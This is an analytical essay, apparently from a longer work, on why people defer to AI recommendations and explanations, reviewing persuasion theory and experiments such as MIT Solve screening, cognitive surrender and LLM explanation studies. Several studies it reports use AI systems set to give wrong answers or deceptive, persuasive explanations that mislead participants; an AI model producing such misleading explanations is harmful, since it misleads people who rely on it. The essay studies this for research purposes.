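Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran the comparison outside the laboratory. They worked with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social-purpose projects, to screen 48 entries to a health equity challenge. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided whether each entry should advance. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with the recommendation alone, and with the recommendation and a written rationale.

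The researchers used an expert panel's judgment as their standard because nobody can look up whether a proposal deserved to advance. A "wrong" recommendation in this experiment is one the panel disagreed with.

As in the mole experiment, the AI's recommendation alone produced much of the effect. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the paper's latest version by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators' decisions matched the AI's recommendation 54% of the time when they could not see it and about 75% of the time when they could, with or without a rationale. The rationale mattered mainly when the AI recommended rejection.

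Lane and colleagues have published several versions of this work, and their account of why the rationale mattered has changed. In the 2024 version, evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 points more often than bare ones on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, but there was no significant difference on objective criteria. Mouse-tracking data showed that evaluators who engaged more with an AI recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a rationale. The researchers took this as evidence of closer scrutiny, but warned that persuasive narratives could also lead people to accept recommendations uncritically.

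The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions and emphasizes the form of the text. The researchers found that evaluators agreed with the AI more when its narratives were persuasive and consistent across criteria, and suggested that people use coherence as a shortcut. Adding the rationale did not improve quality over the bare recommendation.

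By 2026 the researchers' explanation had shifted to whether evaluators check the AI's recommendations. Wright (2026) quotes them in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* as concluding that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In this version, bare recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with a rationale did not. Evaluators who read a rationale rejected more of the entries that the panel would have advanced.

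These accounts can all be partly true, since a person might treat a coherent text as a sign of quality and so stop checking. But each would be classified differently. An evaluator who scrutinises the rationale and then agrees with it has been persuaded by reasons. One who is impressed by its coherence has used the text as a cue. One who reads it instead of the proposal comes close to the 1996 definition of automation bias.

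The evidence for the accounts is weaker than the evidence that the rationale changed decisions, because the researchers randomized the rationale but not how much evaluators clicked. Evaluators who clicked more before overriding the AI may have doubted its recommendation from the start and looked for grounds to reject it.

### The same difference from different causes

Subtracting one condition's results from another's shows how much a group's decisions changed, but not how any one person reached theirs. In the mole experiment, wrong advice did 69% as much harm without a written explanation as with one. This doesn't mean that 69% of the people misled in the explanation group were deferring to the verdict. Someone who would have accepted the bare word "melanoma" may still have read the explanation, looked for a ragged border and been persuaded by the text rather than the verdict.

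The 6.5 points of harm that the text added may also come from both people who weighed the reasons and people who only took the medical terms as a sign of competence. Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent prose may give people an illusion of understanding, and that the mention of an irregular border may lead them to see one in an ambiguous picture. The first is a response to how the text is written and the second to what it describes. The experiment compared written explanations with other forms of output, so it could not separate these effects.

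Dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped laypeople more than heat maps or similar images did, even when the dermatologists thought the written ones poor. Zewe adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This might mean that laypeople were not judging the reasons on their merits, though a phrase like "irregular border", which tells a dermatologist very little, may be a good reason to someone who learned the warning signs of melanoma ten minutes earlier. To find out which part of a text convinces people, researchers have to give everyone an explanation and vary what it contains.

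## Using theories of persuasion to tell a cue from an argument

An audience may agree with a speech because its reasons are good or because the speaker is a professor, and the agreement looks the same either way. Two psychological theories from the 1980s describe when each happens, and the experiments behind them provide a way to tell the two apart that also works for AI explanations.

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to the merits of a message. People receive too many messages to examine them all, so they think carefully about some and very little about others. When they think carefully, they take what the model calls the central route and are persuaded, if at all, by the message's reasons. People who think little may still change their minds by the peripheral route, in which a cue, such as the speaker's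 title, makes the message seem right without any thought about its reasons. How much someone elaborates depends on their motivation and ability, and most cases fall between the two extremes.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people examine all the relevant information. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule they already hold, such as "experts are usually right". *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999), which compares the two models and then criticises both, notes that Chaiken's model lets the two kinds of processing happen together, so a rule about experts can add to the effect of the reasons, be outweighed by them, or bias how the person interprets them. A rule also has an effect only if it comes to mind and the person considers it reliable. Someone who has never thought of computers as good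 at diagnosis has no such rule to apply to a computer's diagnosis of a mole.

### Strong and weak arguments for an exam

Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments in a message and how likable the communicator was. People who were highly involved in the issue changed their opinions more when they received six arguments instead of two, and likability made no difference. People with low involvement responded to likability but not to the number of arguments. But a listener can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number can itself be a cue.

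Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The strong version relied on data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, for instance that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

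Half the students learned that the recording was based on a report by a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other half learned that a high-school class had prepared the report. Half also learned that the university might make changes the following year, which would affect them, while the rest learned that any changes were ten years away. The table shows the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more favourable attitudes.

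| When changes would start | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

For students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments raised the average attitude by about 1.1 and an expert source by about 0.1. For the others, strong arguments raised it by about 0.3 and an expert source by about 0.7. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that featured either sports celebrities or ordinary people (*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*).

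We can apply the same test to an AI explanation by giving some readers good reasons and others bad ones, while keeping the verdict, source and text length the same. For the mole, the good reason could be its ragged border, and the bad one could be that somebody with a similar mole turned out to have melanoma. If far fewer people accept the answer when the reasons are bad, they are weighing the reasons. If acceptance hardly changes with the quality of the reasons but does change with the name of the system or the tone of the text, people are responding to cues. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on AI explanations.

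A reader who passes this test may still accept a wrong answer. Petty and colleagues counted an argument as strong if it had mostly produced favourable thoughts in an earlier group of listeners, whether or not it was sound. In this sense, a ragged border is a strong argument that a mole is cancerous, even when the mole is harmless. The test also compares groups, so it cannot show why a particular person believed a diagnosis.

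Asking people what an explanation said cannot replace the test. In the exam experiment, the number of arguments students recalled had almost no correlation with how far they agreed (0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one). Students whom the exam might affect were much more sensitive to argument quality than the others, but they recalled no more arguments.

People need ability as well as motivation to weigh an argument carefully. The person with the mole has every reason to care about the diagnosis but may not know what a ragged border looks like. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) gave 30 students texts on public issues, half of which required knowledge of chemistry. Students without that knowledge struggled to reason independently about the chemical topics and preferred to rely on the texts' conclusions, though they also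 tended to keep their original opinions. The study is small, but it suggests that high stakes alone will not make laypeople judge an explanation on its merits.

### Several roles for one paragraph

In the elaboration likelihood model, the same feature of a message can affect people differently depending on how much they are thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson give the example of an attractive person advertising a beauty product. To someone paying little attention, the person's looks are a pleasant cue. To someone thinking carefully, they may be an argument, because the product might have contributed to them. The person's looks may also lead someone who is unsure whether to pay attention to read on.

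The paragraph about the mole can likewise be an argument for a reader who compares it with their arm and a sign of competence for one who only notices the medical terms. The two roles are hard to separate even in a good experiment. Students in the exam study rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Attributing the report to the commission rather than the school class made much less difference (6.8 against 5.7).

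This complicates the argument-quality test. A better explanation might make readers more likely to accept a verdict because the reasons support it, or because the system seems more capable and readers therefore trust its verdict. Researchers could check by showing readers the system's next answer without an explanation. If those who saw the better explanation accept that answer more often than those who saw the weaker one, part of the effect came from their opinion of the system.

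The paragraph can also bias what the reader thinks next. After reading about a ragged border, a person may see a slightly uneven edge as ragged, as Xu and colleagues suggested might happen in the dermatology experiment. Kruglanski and Thompson describe work by Chaiken and Maheswaran that found this sort of bias only when the arguments were mixed or ambiguous. If the same is true of pictures, the bias should be strongest for moles that are hard to judge, where an independent look would be most useful.

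Finally, the paragraph can change how much the reader thinks. Petty and colleagues mention an experiment in which rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of involved ones. Similarly, an odd claim in an explanation may prompt the reader to look for old photographs of the mole, while a smooth explanation may make looking seem unnecessary. The paragraph then affects the decision even if the reader never uses its content, because it determines whether they find other evidence.

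### Cue deference as a kind of persuasion

In both models, accepting an answer because a machine gave it is an ordinary case of persuasion by a cue. The person applies a rule such as "this system is usually right" and thinks little about the reasons for the answer. Deference is therefore a form of persuasion in the broad sense, and asking which of the two occurred is less useful than asking how much the person thought and whether they thought about the mole or the machine.

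Even in the narrow sense, persuasion can include deference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence people, but still describes it as working through both routes. Someone trying to change minds can use an impressive title as well as an argument.

But automation bias is a failure to look for information beyond the message, which neither model covers. Elaboration is only thought about the message itself, and the students in Missouri had just a recording to judge, with nothing like the gauges in Skitka's simulator to check it against. So the paragraph may persuade a careful reader through the central route, and that reader also shows weak automation bias if they never open the old photograph of the mole. To classify such a case, we need to know both how carefully the person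 read and whether they looked elsewhere.

### The objection that cues and arguments are both evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that persuasion has one route, not two. In their view, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion using a rule they already believe, and the supposed two routes differ only in the content of the evidence. One person believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, learns from Dr Smith that freon destroys it, and concludes that freon should be banned. Another believes that experts' opinions are valid, learns that Dr Smith is an expert, and reaches the same conclusion.

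They attribute the earlier findings to how researchers had presented the evidence. In the 13 influential experiments they reviewed, the cue came before the arguments in nine and alongside them in four, and it was easier to process in all of them. A line about a Princeton professor takes much less effort to understand than eight arguments. Uninvolved listeners may have used the professor's title because it was short and came first, not because it described the source.

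To test this, they replaced the usual line about the source with a one-page résumé. The letter supported comprehensive exams, and the résumé presented the letter's author as either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education for schoolchildren. This time, the author's expertise made a reliable difference only among involved students. Their average attitude, on a scale from −4 to 4, was 0.22 with the expert and −0.95 with the non-expert.

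In another experiment, some students had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. Remembering the number removed the effect of expertise when the résumé was a page long, but not when it was two sentences long. A further experiment, with 174 students, varied only arguments. Two short arguments at the start influenced uninvolved students more than involved ones, while six longer arguments afterwards influenced involved students more. The older studies had found the same pattern with cues in place of the short arguments.

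Defenders of the two-route models can reply that the long résumé biased the way involved students read the letter, whose arguments were of mixed quality. To check this, Kruglanski and Thompson asked students to list the thoughts they had while reading. Students' thoughts about the exams in general and the arguments they came up with themselves accounted for the effect of expertise, but their thoughts about the letter's arguments did not. Kruglanski and Thompson conclude that this was not central processing as researchers had measured it. However, in 1981 Petty and colleagues had counted people's own arguments as part of the central route, so the résumé may have prompted more elaboration.

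This reply does not explain why the long résumé failed to influence uninvolved students, who should have relied on a cue. Skimming could explain the result, but only if length matters, which is much of what Kruglanski and Thompson claim. The dispute drew fifteen commentaries, and Kruglanski and Thompson maintained their position in a rejoinder, *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999).

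Their experiments are good evidence that length and order matter and that the older studies did not control for them. AI output has the same problem because it usually gives a short verdict followed by a longer explanation. A hurried reader who accepts the verdict and skips the explanation may be avoiding effort, without any special trust in machines. If the reason were three words long and the system's accuracy record filled a page, the same reader might use the reason and ignore the record.

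Even if there is only one process, what people take as evidence still matters for correcting them. Someone who relies on the system's record and someone who relies on the ragged border would be using the same kind of thinking with different premises, but they would still need different remedies.

### Explanations that may help and harm at once

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for two opposite effects of explanations in the same readers. They had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000, with recommendations from an AI. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. The researchers set the AI to be right half the time, which is no better than chance, and did not tell participants how well they or the AI had done.

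The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation. After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations rated it as more transparent.

People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes than others who gave it similar ratings for competence and responsibility (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful changes. The estimated indirect effects were +0.211 through trust in its competence and +0.217 through responsibility. The three effects add up to +0.173, so greater perceived transparency was associated with slightly more harmful changes overall.

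We would expect this if an explanation has several roles. It can help a reader spot a bad recommendation, but it can also make the system seem more competent than it is. The belief that the AI is responsible is another possible cause, because people who think they aren't accountable for the outcome have less motivation to check.

The causal evidence is weak, however. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, so people may have followed the AI first and decided afterwards that it was competent. Ratings of transparency and competence were also closely related (a correlation of 0.77), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of this size. The study supports the idea of opposing effects better than the claim that explanations did harm.

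### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that AI has changed reasoning more deeply than the older theories allow. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. Their evidence comes from three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers.

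Participants worked on seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants with access to AI could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

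In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those who worked alone (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

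The third experiment tested whether people would resist wrong answers if they had a reason to be careful. For each correct answer, one group received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. They also learned after each problem whether they had been right. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The figures for the AI include problems on which participants did not consult it.

| Participants | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
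|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers when they received a reward and feedback, compared with 20.0% without them. But the gap between their accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong hardly changed (35.5 points with reward and feedback, 37.8 without), because they also did better when it was right. Since the same people received both the reward and the feedback, we can't tell which mattered. A reward motivates people to think more, while feedback also shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes, which makes the chatbot a weaker cue.

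In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer they had asked for. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. As in Matschak and colleagues' study, participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced the ratings.

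Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a wrong AI as cognitive surrender, because the person gave the AI's answer. That count includes anyone who thought about the rationale and found it convincing, as well as anyone who would have made the same mistake alone. Some people probably would have, since the AI's wrong answer was the tempting one and people without AI got only 45.8% of the problems right in the first experiment. Accuracy fell to 31.5% when the AI was wrong, which is better evidence that the AI misled people, though it doesn't show how carefully they read its rationale.

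### Whether a third system is needed

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3 for reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI. They argue that two-system theories assume all thinking happens in a person's head, and so cannot explain what happens when people hand it over to a machine.

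This criticism applies less well to the persuasion models, which have always included outside sources. The commission chaired by the Princeton professor was one such source, and the uninvolved students relied on it without examining its arguments. What Shaw and Nave call surrender looks much like peripheral or heuristic processing with an AI as the source.

The conditions that changed people's behavior are the ones the older models predict. Trust in the source makes a cue more effective, rewards increase motivation, and time pressure reduces the ability to think. Shaw and Nave also measured people's enjoyment of effortful thinking, using a scale that Cacioppo and Petty devised, and found that those who enjoyed it more were less affected by whether the AI was right.

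Kruglanski and Thompson's standard for separating two processes is that some condition should affect one differently from the other. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. When they pooled the data from all three experiments, this limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without AI, 13.5 points when the AI was right and 11.3 points when it was wrong. These losses are too similar to suggest a separate system.

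Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from an ordinary shortcut by arguing that feedback about errors should weaken a shortcut based on the AI's apparent accuracy. Feedback together with rewards did make people reject more wrong answers. Many still followed the AI, but a shortcut might also persist after a handful of problems, especially when the chatbot is right about half the time.

The persuasion models start when a message arrives, so they leave out the choice of whether to ask for one, which Shaw and Nave studied. Participants who trusted AI more asked more often, and in the first experiment those who enjoyed effortful thinking asked less often. A full account of how people use chatbots has to explain that choice, but explaining it doesn't obviously require a third system, because people make a similar choice when they use a calculator or phone a knowledgeable friend.

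A stronger case for System 3 would need a comparison with human advice. Researchers could give people the same answers and rationales, attribute them to an AI or to a human expert, and vary the quality of the rationale. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, advice changed people's decisions when it was labelled as coming from an AI but not when it was labelled as coming from an expert, so the AI label may be an unusually powerful cue. But the two older models could explain people following AI advice more often, so the comparison would also have to show that people process it differently.

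## Testing whether readers respond to style or to substance

The argument-quality test changes the reasons in an explanation and leaves its style alone. Researchers can also change the style and keep the reasons the same. They could, for example, make the paragraph about the mole longer, smoother or more forceful without adding any reason to believe the diagnosis. People who weigh the reasons should not be swayed by such changes. If neither the style nor the reasons make a difference, people may be accepting the answer because a machine gave it, or they may have already held the same view.

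### Reasons with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but carries no information. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz studied 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine. An experimenter asked each person for permission to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard that the experimenter was in a rush, and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine. The request counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. The table shows how many people agreed.

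| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

With small requests, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, so people seem to have responded to the form of the sentence. With large requests, only the real reason helped. This fits the theories of persuasion, in which people think harder about a message when more depends on it. But each small-request group had only about 15 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of about five people. Doing someone a favour also differs from believing a claim, and people may have taken any "because" as a sign of politeness or urgency.

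For the mole, an empty explanation might be "This is melanoma because the image shows features of melanoma." If people accept the diagnosis as often with this sentence as with the paragraph on asymmetry and border, and more often than with the bare word "melanoma", they are responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content. If only the paragraph raises acceptance above the bare word, they are responding to the content. If acceptance is the same in all three cases, the result suggests that they are deferring to the verdict.

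Eiband and colleagues ran this comparison with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). In a laboratory study, 30 people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. People reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations. With about ten people per group, however, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured only reported trust, not whether people accepted bad recommendations.

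### Ease of reading

Fluency is the ease with which someone reads and understands a text. People notice that a statement feels easy to understand, but they often don't notice why. Familiar statements feel easy, and a statement someone has seen before is more likely to be true than one just made up, so ease is a reasonable sign of truth in everyday life. It misleads people when it comes from something unrelated to whether the statement is true, such as clear print.

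In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily readable statements true more often than chance, but not the others. The colour of the letters is unrelated to where Osorno is, so the readers were not responding to evidence. But few people know where Osorno is, and a reader with other grounds for judgment might have ignored the colour.

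The effect of fluency is harder to isolate in an explanation than in a single sentence. If people accept a diagnosis more often when the paragraph explaining it is smooth than when it is clumsy, they may be mistaking ease of reading for truth, or they may have failed to follow the reasons in the clumsy version. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by also testing smooth and clumsy versions of a bad argument. If people weigh reasons, smooth prose should make them less likely to accept the bad argument, because its flaws are easier to see. If they mistake ease for truth, smooth prose should make them more likely to accept both good and bad arguments.

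Fluency is a poorer guide to substance than it used to be, because language models write smoothly whatever position they support. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, had 62 students ask ChatGPT for an argumentative essay on either robots that care for the elderly or the four-day working week. Most of the essays on robots followed the same six-paragraph plan. Students often acknowledged the benefits described, but their ethical concerns tended to persist or grow. So a fluent case doesn't always persuade readers, although the study had no less fluent essays for comparison.

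### Length

A longer explanation may convince people because it gives more reasons or because it looks thorough. If the extra text contains useful reasons, it should help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but if it only looks thorough, it should make them more confident in both.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured confidence and discrimination separately. They showed 179 people three language models' answers to exam or trivia questions. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of how sure the model was.

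People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none. People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no explanation (a Bayes factor above 100).

To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one. In a separate experiment, people who read the models' default explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were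 doubtful, but readers got little of it from the text.

Steyvers and colleagues infer that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. But careful readers might have done no better, because someone who knows no physics can read every word of an explanation about two colliding carts and still be unable to find the error. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%.

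Readers also responded strongly to whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers had varied this wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so it didn't help readers judge accuracy in this experiment. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. They could do this without weighing the model's reasons, so readers who accept more right answers than wrong ones may be following a reliable cue rather than evaluating the argument.

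### Persuasive tone

If readers accept an AI answer more often when it makes the same case more forcefully, they are treating the tone as a cue. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, with 320 people in eight groups of 40.

Participants saw a table of facts about a person. Half of the groups predicted whether the person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

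Only the neutral explanations clearly increased people's reliance on the AI over the bare prediction (p = .03). The researchers had expected reliance to rise as the explanations became more persuasive, but the increase was less certain with mildly persuasive text (p just under .09) and tapered off with extremely persuasive text. The effect was small, with explanation type accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance that the other factors left unexplained. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four conditions (p = .44).

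Tone therefore did not matter, at least not in the direction the researchers expected. People in the extreme condition also took longer to respond, so the exaggeration may have made some of them wary. The extreme explanations combined stronger persuasion with manipulative language, so it is hard to say which readers reacted to.

An exploratory analysis found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions about as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. In this task, that is only weak evidence that people did not weigh the reasons. Suppose a student who studies ten hours a week and has never failed a course fails this one. An explanation for the wrong prediction, "pass", can cite true and relevant facts that are just as good as those about a similar student who passed, so a careful reader should find both explanations equally convincing.

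### Contradictions and sources

A better way to test whether people weigh reasons is to show them wrong answers whose explanations contain a flaw that readers could catch. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They added links to sources for some answers. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

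| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the AI gave no explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Many participants would presumably have given the wrong answer without the AI, so the 78.2% agreement rate does not measure deference. Explanations raised agreement by 11 points when the AI was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The 4.6-point increase could be due to chance, and agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise because it started higher.

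Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. Readers could not distinguish the two, even though each explanation concerned a plain matter of fact.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). They also rated the inconsistent explanations as poorer justifications (5.13 against 5.59).

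Some people evidently read closely enough to notice the contradictions. But these occurred naturally in the answers to three questions, which may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The Brazil explanation also gave readers the figures they needed for the right answer, so we can't tell whether people rejected it because they worked out the fraction or because a system that contradicts itself seems unreliable. A participant in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues gave the second kind of reason, saying that ChatGPT's inconsistent answers made them trust it less.

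Links to sources raised agreement with the AI's right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. If links only made an answer look credible, agreement should have risen in both cases, so some people must have learned something from them. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and when the AI was wrong, links still raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some readers seem to have used the links as evidence, while others seem to have responded only to their presence.

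### Valid and invalid arguments for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested false explanations of news headlines. The 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. For 289 of them, the feedback was only a label, "true" or "false". The other 300 also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About half the labels were wrong, and each wrong label in the second group came with an argument for it.

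A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding the explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 (p = .009) and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72 (p = .0001). Most of the harm therefore came from the label, as it did from the diagnosis alone in the dermatology experiment.

The researchers then compared logically valid and invalid explanations. In a valid argument, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. "Every mole with a ragged border is a melanoma, and this border is ragged" is a valid argument for diagnosing melanoma, even though its first premise is false. "This border is ragged, and melanoma is a dangerous cancer" is an invalid one, because both premises may be true without the mole being a melanoma. If readers check whether the reasons support the answer, invalid arguments should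 persuade them less.

For false headlines, belief was 0.35 lower when the explanation was invalid (p = .02), a difference about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation. For true headlines, a weaker argument should have left belief higher, but belief was an estimated 0.31 lower, which could be chance (p = .13). Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical argument to believe something false, but that even an illogical one can make them doubt something true. That is possible, but the 28 headlines also differed in subject and plausibility, and the researchers did not write both a valid and an invalid argument for the same false claim.

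Validity is also a strict standard that most good medical reasoning would fail. For example, "The border is ragged, and ragged borders are a warning sign of melanoma" is invalid by this standard because many ragged moles are harmless, but it is a sensible reason to suspect melanoma. A reader who accepts an invalid argument may be careless or may be giving reasonable weight to incomplete evidence.

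When the AI gave a false label without an explanation, people who said they trusted the AI more moved further towards that label, as we would expect if they were deferring. Trust made no reliable difference to the extra effect of the explanations (p = .79 for true headlines and .59 for false ones). This is some evidence that the explanations did more than strengthen deference, but participants rated their trust after the task, and the study may have missed a modest link.

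Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. As in the dermatology experiment, people may have had further to move towards the wrong answer than towards the right one, so this result does not show that lies make better arguments.

### Arguments on one side or both

An explanation can also include reasons against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared this format with more common ones. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 for each format, to judge whether an AI had correctly solved each of eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the solutions were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

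One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw an explanation written afterwards by a different model, which argued for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other. In the table, "false trust" is the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

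| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures fit this conclusion poorly. The share of right answers that people accepted was 14.6 percentage points higher with a reasoning trace, while the share of wrong answers they accepted was almost exactly the same. If people had been responding only to the appearance of careful reasoning, they should have accepted more wrong answers too. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

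The one-sided argument comes closer to the description, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points. Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, 7.3 points below the rate for the answer alone, as we would expect if they weighed the objections. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

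People's sense of having understood was unreliable. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the reasoning trace helpful in only 56.5%. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Users' ratings of whether an explanation made sense to them are therefore a better indicator of whether they accepted the answer than of whether they assessed it well.

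### False arguments without a visible flaw

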